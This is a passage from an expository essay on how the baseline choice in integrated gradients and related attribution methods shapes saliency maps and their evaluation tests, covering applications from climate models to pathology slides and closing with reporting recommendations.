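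In 2024, Stefan Blücher and colleagues proposed Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG), which is also insertion minus deletion. They had found that the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the fill, and reported that SRG made it more consistent. Picard and colleagues retested SRG with 12 methods and 10 fills, and found it as unstable as the tests it combines. They attribute the earlier result to its fills, which were all mild and left much of the information in place. The linear calculation supports their finding, since subtracting one test from the other can't make different fills produce the same winner.

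### Stable scores from strange images

Insertion was the exception in Picard and colleagues' experiments. Its ranking of the methods hardly changed across the 11 fills on ResNet50, although it was somewhat less stable on the vision transformer. This stability does not make insertion more reliable than deletion. They found that about 80% of the insertion score comes from off-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score comes from images that are fairly ordinary for the network.

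Picard and colleagues measured how strange each altered image was by the distance from its internal features in the network to those of the nearest ordinary image. In a deletion test, the output is high only at the start, while the photograph is nearly intact, so the score accumulates there. Insertion begins with an image of pure fill. A good map raises the output while most of the photograph is still missing, so much of the score comes from images unlike anything in the training set. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly measures how well a map moves the input away from these strange images, and that this is why the fill hardly affects the ranking.

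They want a fill that removes information while keeping the image similar to the training data. They found a trade-off among existing fills, as those that lowered the logits most also pushed the images furthest from the training data. Most of the fills also gave the network information of their own. ResNet50 often predicted some class with high confidence from an image made only of fill, much as Jain and colleagues saw blacked-out photographs classified as crossword puzzles.

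They propose searching for an image that produces zero activation in the network's second-to-last layer. The final layer then receives only zeros, so the logits equal its constant bias terms. The search keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average, which helps the image look natural, and adjusts only the positions of the waves. They made such images for nine ImageNet networks, and the results vary greatly between networks.

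By their two measures, this fill gives a better trade-off than the others, but it has a built-in advantage on both. Zero activation guarantees low logits, and it keeps the distance to the nearest ordinary image no larger than the size of the smallest feature vector in the data. Neither measure shows that a deletion test with this fill ranks the maps correctly. In the linear model, the test would favour integrated gradients with the zero-activation image as its baseline.

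Another option is to have a generative model paint something plausible into the deleted region. Picard and colleagues object to this, adapting a well-known example. Suppose a network recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. A correct map highlights the snow, so the test deletes it, and the generator uses the rest of the photograph to paint in more snow. The output doesn't fall, and the correct map gets a bad score. If a wrong map highlights the dog, the generator may replace the dog with snow as well, which gives the network even more of the feature it relies on. They also show two very different masks, one of scattered random pixels and one with more structure, that led a generator to rebuild much the same picture, so both maps would have received the same deletion score.

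Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to meet this objection in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*. Their test, FUD, keeps the pixels that a map ranks highest and regenerates the rest with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. After the first few steps, they also push the new pixels away from anything the classifier counts as evidence for the original class. In the husky example, this should discourage the diffusion model from generating more snow.

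The resulting images are less strange. Zhu and colleagues ran a detector that tries to tell test images from ordinary photographs, with scores ranging from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. For ResNet-50, it scored 0.897 on images from insertion and deletion tests and 0.686 on images from FUD. The network's confidence also fell more steadily under FUD as pixels were removed. For maps from integrated gradients, a measure of steadiness called Kendall's τ rose from 0.22 to 0.69, so the share of pairs of steps in the expected order rose from about 61% to 85%. For expected gradients, τ rose from 0.57 to 0.83.

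A steadier fall doesn't show that the test is more accurate, because part of the fall may come from the push against the original class. As the generator controls more of the image, the test steers more pixels away from that class. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They don't run the test on the lowest-ranked pixels alone, partly because the push would then act like an adversarial attack and make the results unstable. The test also takes a few seconds per image at each masking step, whereas filling with zeros is almost instantaneous.

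### Retraining the network

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic remedy in 2019, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). They delete the top-scored pixels from every training and test image, train a new network from scratch, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Because the new network is trained on thousands of altered images, they are no longer unfamiliar to it. It can also learn to ignore the fill value, which should make the choice of fill less important.

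Yang and colleagues object that the retrained network isn't the one the map was meant to explain. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a case where this leads to the wrong conclusion. Suppose two features nearly always agree, and the original network uses only the first. A correct map credits only the first. If we delete that feature and retrain, the new network learns to use the second and is just as accurate, so the correct map appears worthless. A map that wrongly credited both features would appear much better, because deleting both would make the new network much less accurate.

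Neighbouring pixels in photographs are so alike that many features agree in this way. ROAR therefore measures where information about the class is in the dataset, rather than what a given network uses. This is close to the distinction between being true to the data and true to the model in the debate over Shapley values.

The deleted region can also leak information through its shape. With a black baseline, all the scores for a handwritten white 8 on a black background are on its strokes. Deleting the top-scored pixels and filling them with grey leaves a grey 8, which a retrained network can easily learn to read. A map that traces the strokes more exactly therefore does worse on the test, because the retrained network loses less accuracy.

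*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses both a retraining test and ROAD, a later test meant to reduce this leak. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 30% after half of the pixels were deleted by the spectral method's ranking and the model was retrained, lower than for any rival method. On ImageNet with ResNet18, the main ROAD score, where higher is better, was 0.151 for integrated gradients from zero and 0.252 for the blur path of Xu and colleagues. The gap suggests that blur's good results aren't entirely due to leaks. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the blur path differs from a straight line along its whole length, not only at its start.

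### Scrambling the weights

Weight-randomisation checks, like the one Julius Adebayo and colleagues used against integrated gradients, test whether an attribution map changes when random numbers replace the network's trained weights. They delete no pixels, so they need no fill.

A map can fail the check without being faulty. Expected gradients failed it on the digits whose scattered noise encoded the label, but Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee admit that they designed the dataset to produce this result, and that people would normally run the check on unmodified images. They also worry more generally that nobody knows what the map for an accurate network should look like, since ImageNet networks of different designs can all perform well and have very different maps. Passing the check isn't strong evidence that a map is good, since a map of freshly drawn random numbers would pass every time.

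The check is particularly unsuitable for comparing baselines, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ leaves a faint copy of the picture on the map, and the strength of that copy depends on the baseline. Suppose that two networks have gradients that are pure random noise, and that the pixel values are spread evenly between black and white. With a black baseline, the absolute scores from the two networks have a correlation of about 0.30. With the maximum-distance baseline, every pixel differs from its baseline by at least half the range, so the copy is much fainter and the correlation is about 0.06. Maximum distance would do far better on the check, although neither baseline's map contains any information about the networks.

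## Is there a right baseline, or does the choice set the question?

Deletion tests alone aren't enough to choose a baseline, because the fill each test uses favours some baselines over others. The mathematical argument for integrated gradients over rival methods doesn't settle the choice either, because it holds equally well for every baseline.

### What the axioms leave open

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, prove that integrated gradients is the only method with a certain set of properties. They treat completeness as part of what attribution means and add five more:

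- Linearity: the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.
- Dummy: a pixel that the model ignores scores zero.
- Symmetry: interchangeable pixels get equal scores if they have equal values in the picture and equal values in the baseline.
- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the pixels and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the pixel values.
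- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, and adjusting the model to match, leaves its score unchanged. A model that uses temperature should give the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

None of these determines which baseline to use, and the last one makes all baselines equivalent for the theorem's purposes. The proof begins by shifting and flipping each feature so that the baseline is zero. For example, in the two-pixel model f = x₁ × x₂ with a white baseline, we can measure each pixel by its darkness, u = 1 − x₁ and v = 1 − x₂. White becomes (0, 0), the image (1, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.5), and the model becomes (1 − u)(1 − v). The scores are still 0 and −0.5.

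The axioms come from economics, where they are used to split the cost of a shared project. Zero is the obvious baseline there, because it is the demand of a participant who asks for nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues noted in 2017 that cost-sharing is the attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero. A pixel with the value zero still has a colour, so it isn't equivalent to a participant who asks for nothing.

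### What replaces an absent feature

Shapley values have the same gap. The theorem that makes them the unique fair way to divide a payoff assumes a known payoff for every subset of players, but a model has no output for a subset of its features. Sundararajan and Najmi compare three ways to define one: averaging the model's output over the training examples that match the features present (the conditional choice), taking the absent values from a single baseline, and averaging over many baselines.

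In one example, the model outputs y² and ignores its other input, x. The input to explain is (5, 5), where the output is 25. Nearly all the training examples are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, so the average output is about 2.5.

| Source of the absent values | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples that match the features present | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 0 | 24 |
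| Baseline (1, 2) | 0 | 21 |
| Both baselines, averaged | 0 | 22.5 |

In the first row, x gets half the credit because knowing that x is 5 is enough to identify the one training example with an output of 25. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model of diabetes that used only three of its ten features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data so that no two patients shared a value, the matching method gave all ten features identical scores.

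Every row is a Shapley value, so the uniqueness theorem can be cited in favor of any of them. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this makes the theorem "meaningless" as a reason to prefer one. Their own uniqueness results start from a stated baseline.

Two attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (5, 1). Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₂, because x₂ is the smaller value everywhere between the baseline and the input. The Shapley value switches features on one at a time and averages over both orders. The output stays at 0 until both features are on, so each gets 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5, which doesn't follow from their definition. The 2017 paper gives halves for a similar example.) Sundararajan and Najmi see no clear reason to prefer either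 answer.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a negative result about using scores from any complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, to infer how a model would respond if a feature changed slightly.

Suppose the model could behave in one of two ways near the feature's current value, such as its output rising or falling as the feature increases. A test is any rule that uses the score to choose between them. Its sensitivity and specificity are its worst-case chances of being right under each behaviour. By the theorem, these add up to at most 1, so no test has a higher sum than a coin flip. The theorem applies to any class of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as reasonably large ReLU networks do.

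A single pixel shows why. If its value is 0.8 and the baseline is 0 (black), then by completeness its score is f(0.8) − f(0). Suppose two networks both output 0.8 at the pixel's current value, but one has a slope of 1 there and the other a slope of −1. Neither slope limits the output at black, because a network can bend anywhere in between. If both networks output 0.3 at black, both scores are 0.5, although brightening the pixel slightly raises one output and lowers the other. If both output 0.8 at black, both scores are zero, although both networks respond to the pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model that has both.

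The baseline makes this construction possible. The theorem assumes that at least some of the baseline's weight lies outside the small range of values the user cares about. If the baseline lay inside that range, the local behaviour would determine both of the outputs whose difference is the score, so the score would carry some information. A black baseline is outside the range for any pixel that isn't nearly black. With training images as baselines, one image outside the range is enough. A baseline very close to the picture would escape the theorem, but it would bring back saturation.

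Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions fail on real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Integrated gradients was close to random guessing in almost every experiment, whether the baseline was all zeros or each feature's minimum. Plain gradients did no better on the three image datasets, so the experiments give no reason to switch to them for images. The image experiments also tested just ten pixels per picture, one at a time, and changing one pixel rarely affects an image classifier much.

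The theorem is about one attribution method at a time and a particular use of its scores, though Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a proof that attribution methods must disagree. Completeness still holds, so the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

### The baseline as part of the question

On one view, a map explains only why the model's output for the image differs from its output for the baseline. Changing the baseline then changes the question, so two maps from different baselines don't contradict each other.

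Merrick and Taly (2019) develop this view for Shapley values in *The Explanation Game*. They show that when the absent features come from a reference distribution, the scores are an average of comparisons, each with a single reference input. They connect this to norm theory in psychology (Kahneman and Miller, 1986). In that theory, people judge an event against the more normal alternatives it brings to mind, and when they ask why it happened, they want to know what made the difference.

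One of their examples is a model that recommends movers for a removal company. It outputs 1 for men who are good lifters and 0 for everyone else. This is the two-pixel model again, since the output is x₁ × x₂ with "male" and "good lifter" each equal to 0 or 1. To explain why the model recommended a man who lifts well, we can compare him with each kind of applicant in the data:

| Compared with | Share of applicants | Score of "male" | Score of "good lifter" |
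|---|---|---|---|
| A man who lifts poorly | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| A woman who lifts poorly | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A man who lifts well | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The average matches the scores that Merrick and Taly report for KernelSHAP, a common Shapley method, and expected gradients gives the same scores. Sex looks almost irrelevant, although the model never recommends a woman, because most of the comparisons are with other men, and sex makes no difference in those. A comparison with a woman who lifts well would give "male" a score of 1 and "good lifter" a score of 0. An investigator of discrimination would want that comparison, but an average over the data never includes it because the data contains no such woman.

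Merrick and Taly recommend three steps: formulate the contrast by choosing the references, approximate the scores with confidence intervals, and then explain the result. Most software instead chooses the references without telling the user.

### Climate maps

Mamalakis and colleagues make the same argument for climate science in *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022). They trained a network to estimate global average temperature from a map of one year's temperatures in a climate simulation, then compared attribution maps made with different baselines. They argue that attribution is ill-defined without a stated baseline, even for very simple models.

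To see why, suppose a model computes global temperature as the plain average of two regions, the tropics at 27°C and the Arctic at −10°C, which gives 8.5°C. In the past, the tropics averaged 26°C and the Arctic −14°C.

| Baseline | Score of the tropics | Score of the Arctic | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | 13.5 | −5 | 8.5 |
| Past average | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

In the first row, which explains why the globe is as warm as it is, the tropics account for all the warming. In the second, which explains why the globe is warmer than it used to be, the Arctic accounts for four fifths of the change. Both rows are correct, but a scientist studying recent warming with a baseline of zero would point to the wrong region.

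The temperature that a zero baseline represents also depends on the units. If the data were in Fahrenheit, a baseline of zeros would mean −17.8°C, and the Arctic's score would be about +3.9 in Celsius terms instead of −5. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because it applies only if we convert the baseline along with the data.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that methods without an explicit baseline still have an implicit one. For example, multiplying the gradient by the input amounts to comparing the input with one of all zeros. Climate scientists often express their data as standardised departures from the usual climate, so zero means the usual climate. The zero baseline therefore corresponds to the first row of the table for raw temperatures and to the second for standardised ones.

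### Baselines from a rival class

For image classifiers, the natural contrast is often another class. *GANMEX* (2020) explains why an image belongs to one class rather than another specified class, which matters most when the two are similar. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones, and includes the classifier being explained in the training. The resulting baseline approximates the closest realistic image of the other class.

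The ideal baseline for explaining why a model classified an image as "zebra" rather than "horse" would be the same animal in the same field without its stripes. Everything except the stripes would match the baseline and score zero. The same effect hides the black parts of a killer whale when the baseline is black, but here it is useful because it removes whatever the two classes have in common.

*GANMEX* reports clearer maps and better results on several measures, including the weight-randomisation check. If the baseline is generated afresh for each network, the method itself partly produces the improvement on that check, because the classifier then influences the baseline as well as the gradients. The maps also depend on the generator. If the generator changes the grass as well as the stripes, the grass can receive attribution, but only if the classifier responds to grass.

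That condition is the reason to combine a generated image with an attribution map. In *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), Sobieski and Biecek edit an image with a diffusion model until the classifier changes its decision, then use the edited image as the baseline. Some of the changes may not have affected the classifier, and the attribution map is meant to separate these from the ones that did.

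### Tissue slides

The scanned microscope slides used to diagnose cancer are too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts each slide into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding, and combines the embeddings into one prediction. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) found that the usual baselines work badly on these embeddings. An embedding of zeros doesn't represent an empty patch and may have some unintended meaning. The average embedding leans towards whichever class is most common. Randomly chosen patches may come from slides of the same class as the one being explained, in which case the signs of disease largely cancel out. To explain a slide with a tumour, Vu and colleagues therefore draw the baseline patches from slides without one.

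They also replace the class score with the squared distance between the logits at each point on the path and the logits at the baseline. By completeness, the patch scores then add up to the squared distance between the slide's logits and the baseline's.

This second change also alters the question, because a distance has no direction. Suppose the baseline's logits are 2 for "normal" and −1 for "tumour". A slide with logits of −1 and 3 has moved towards "tumour", and one with logits of 5 and −5 has moved further towards "normal", but both are at a squared distance of 25. A positive score therefore means that a patch made the prediction differ from the baseline's, not that the patch is evidence of a tumour. Ordinary integrated gradients on the tumour logit, with the same baseline patches, would keep the direction.

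Vu and colleagues report better results than other methods on slides of breast, kidney and lung cancer. Their two new measures start with patches from the opposite class and replace them with the highest-scoring patches from the slide. The baseline also comes from opposite-class patches, and such a test tends to favour a baseline that matches its starting patches. It can support their method for distinguishing tumour from non-tumour, but it can't show that non-tumour patches are the best baseline in general.

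### The case for a default

Many people who look at an attribution map want to know why the network labelled the picture "goldfinch" and have no rival class in mind, so a signal-free image seems a fair default. Sundararajan and colleagues' rule that the network's output at the baseline should be near zero is meant to let the reader ignore the baseline. A fixed default also makes maps easier to compare across pictures. Sundararajan and Najmi value the freedom to choose a baseline, but they admit that choosing one and interpreting its effect is an extra burden on the user, and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

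I find this argument convincing for the total of the scores but much less so for the map. A black image, a noise image and a photograph of a lorry may all have a goldfinch probability near zero. Maps made with these baselines would then add up to about the same number, but that total could be spread over quite different pixels, so each map partly reflects the choice of baseline.

The question "why goldfinch?" probably also implies a contrast. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* cites Tim Miller's 2019 survey of the social sciences, which found that people explain things through contrasts. Context usually supplies the alternative. A birdwatcher probably means "rather than some other finch", and an engineer who suspects that the network relies on the background may mean "rather than an empty garden". Hardly anyone means "rather than a black image".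 If a user has no particular alternative in mind, "rather than what the network usually outputs" is probably closer to what they mean, and that contrast calls for a reference distribution of ordinary images.

### Choosing the map that suits

A more serious objection is that if every baseline is legitimate, an analyst can try several and publish the most convenient map. This is easy because a mid-toned pixel's score can change sign with the baseline. The analyst can also hide any region of a picture by copying it into the baseline, which gives its pixels a score of zero. The scores will still sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline.

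A baseline chosen for a good reason can have the same effect. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a bank explaining a refused loan should use a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Suppose a model gives 3 points for a diploma and 4 for being under 60, and refuses a loan to an applicant over 60 with no diploma, who scores 0.

| Baseline | Score of the missing diploma | Score of age |
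|---|---|---|
| Under 60, with a diploma | −3 | −4 |
| Over 60, with a diploma | −3 | 0 |

The second row is useful to the applicant, who can get a diploma but can't change their age. A regulator who saw only that row would conclude that the bank ignores age. The contrastive view doesn't prevent this mistake, because the bank could truthfully say that it had answered a different question.

### Question first, then baseline

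The best protection is to write down the question before computing any maps. For example, "Why did the network label this scan as diseased rather than healthy?" rules out a black image and most noise images as baselines. Writing the question down also lets a reader object to it, as the regulator would.

Reporting the baseline is the next step. Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies, of which six items bear directly on the baseline:

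| Item | What to state | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the exact output explained | Logits and probabilities give different totals for the same baseline |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the scores became a picture | Absolute values hide whether the baseline made a score negative |
| R3 | The baseline, or the reference distribution and number of samples | It supplies the comparison |
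| R5 | The path and the number of steps | A different path from the same baseline gives different scores |
| R7 | The approximation error, random seeds and variation | Nobody can repeat a map from one noise image without its seed |
| R10 | Known failures that could apply | Examples are a hidden colour or blends unlike real photographs |

Sarpong and Commey's worked example for an image is a map of the predicted class's logit in ResNet-50, with a blurred baseline (a standard deviation of 30 pixels) and 200 steps, which came within 1% of the result with 2,000 steps. A reader would also need to know whether the map shows signed or absolute scores, which item R2 requires them to state. They give an insertion score of 0.74 without naming the starting image, although they point out that the score depends on it. They also leave out the network's output for the blurred image and their reason for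 choosing blur. Item R3 requires neither, and I would add both.

Sarpong and Commey hold that a map's dependence on its baseline is correct behaviour, and a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the map as the canonical one. This standard would allow an analyst to try twenty baselines and accurately report only the one that worked, so a report should also list the others. Elsewhere in the survey they call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images, although by their own account a baseline can only be wrong for a particular question. They suggest blurred or average images as better choices, citing *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, but that article ends with "no conclusion about which one is the 'best.'"

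When several baselines fit the same question, it helps to show how the map varies between them. Black, grey, blurred and noisy images are all attempts to represent "nothing", and if their maps highlight different regions, the reader should know that the answer is uncertain. For the grey pixel in the two-pixel model, the range from 0.25 against black to −0.5 against white is more informative than any single score. Differences between baselines that fit different questions, as in the two loan explanations, don't indicate uncertainty, and averaging the results would answer neither question.

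The same applies within a reference distribution. The average score for "male" is 0.05, but the score is 0.5 in every comparison with a woman. Showing the spread of the separate comparisons, or grouping the references by type, would reveal this difference.

### Wrong for the question

A baseline can still be wrong after the analyst has stated the question. Suppose we want to know why a network chose "goldfinch" rather than "canary", and we use a photograph of a canary as the baseline. The network may not classify that photograph as a canary. If the goldfinch logit exceeds the canary logit by 6 for our picture and by 5 for the baseline, the scores for that difference add up to only 1, and the map leaves most of the choice unexplained. The analyst can easily check this by running the network on the baseline.

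The output we explain has to fit the question, as the baseline does. The probability of "goldfinch" is almost zero for a canary, a lorry or a black image, so the attributions add up to nearly the same total whichever of these baselines we use. If the question is why the model predicted goldfinch rather than canary, the difference between the goldfinch and canary logits is a better output to explain, because it includes the canary class directly.

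The baseline may also differ from the picture in ways we didn't mean to ask about. If the goldfinch is on a thistle and the canary is in a cage, the thistle and the cage bars can get credit. That credit is correct if we are comparing the two photographs, but misleading if we want to compare the birds. The opposite mistake is to use a baseline that matches the picture in the respect we want to study, as a black baseline does for the killer whale. Completeness still holds exactly, so the usual numerical check doesn't reveal the problem.

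Some questions have no suitable baseline, such as whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise the output. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to this question, and it is more reliable to change the pixel and run the network again. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a real response. The estimate is for a response of at least 1% in the output when the pixels change by 5%, and it assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. This takes far more computation than an attribution map, but it doesn't require a baseline.
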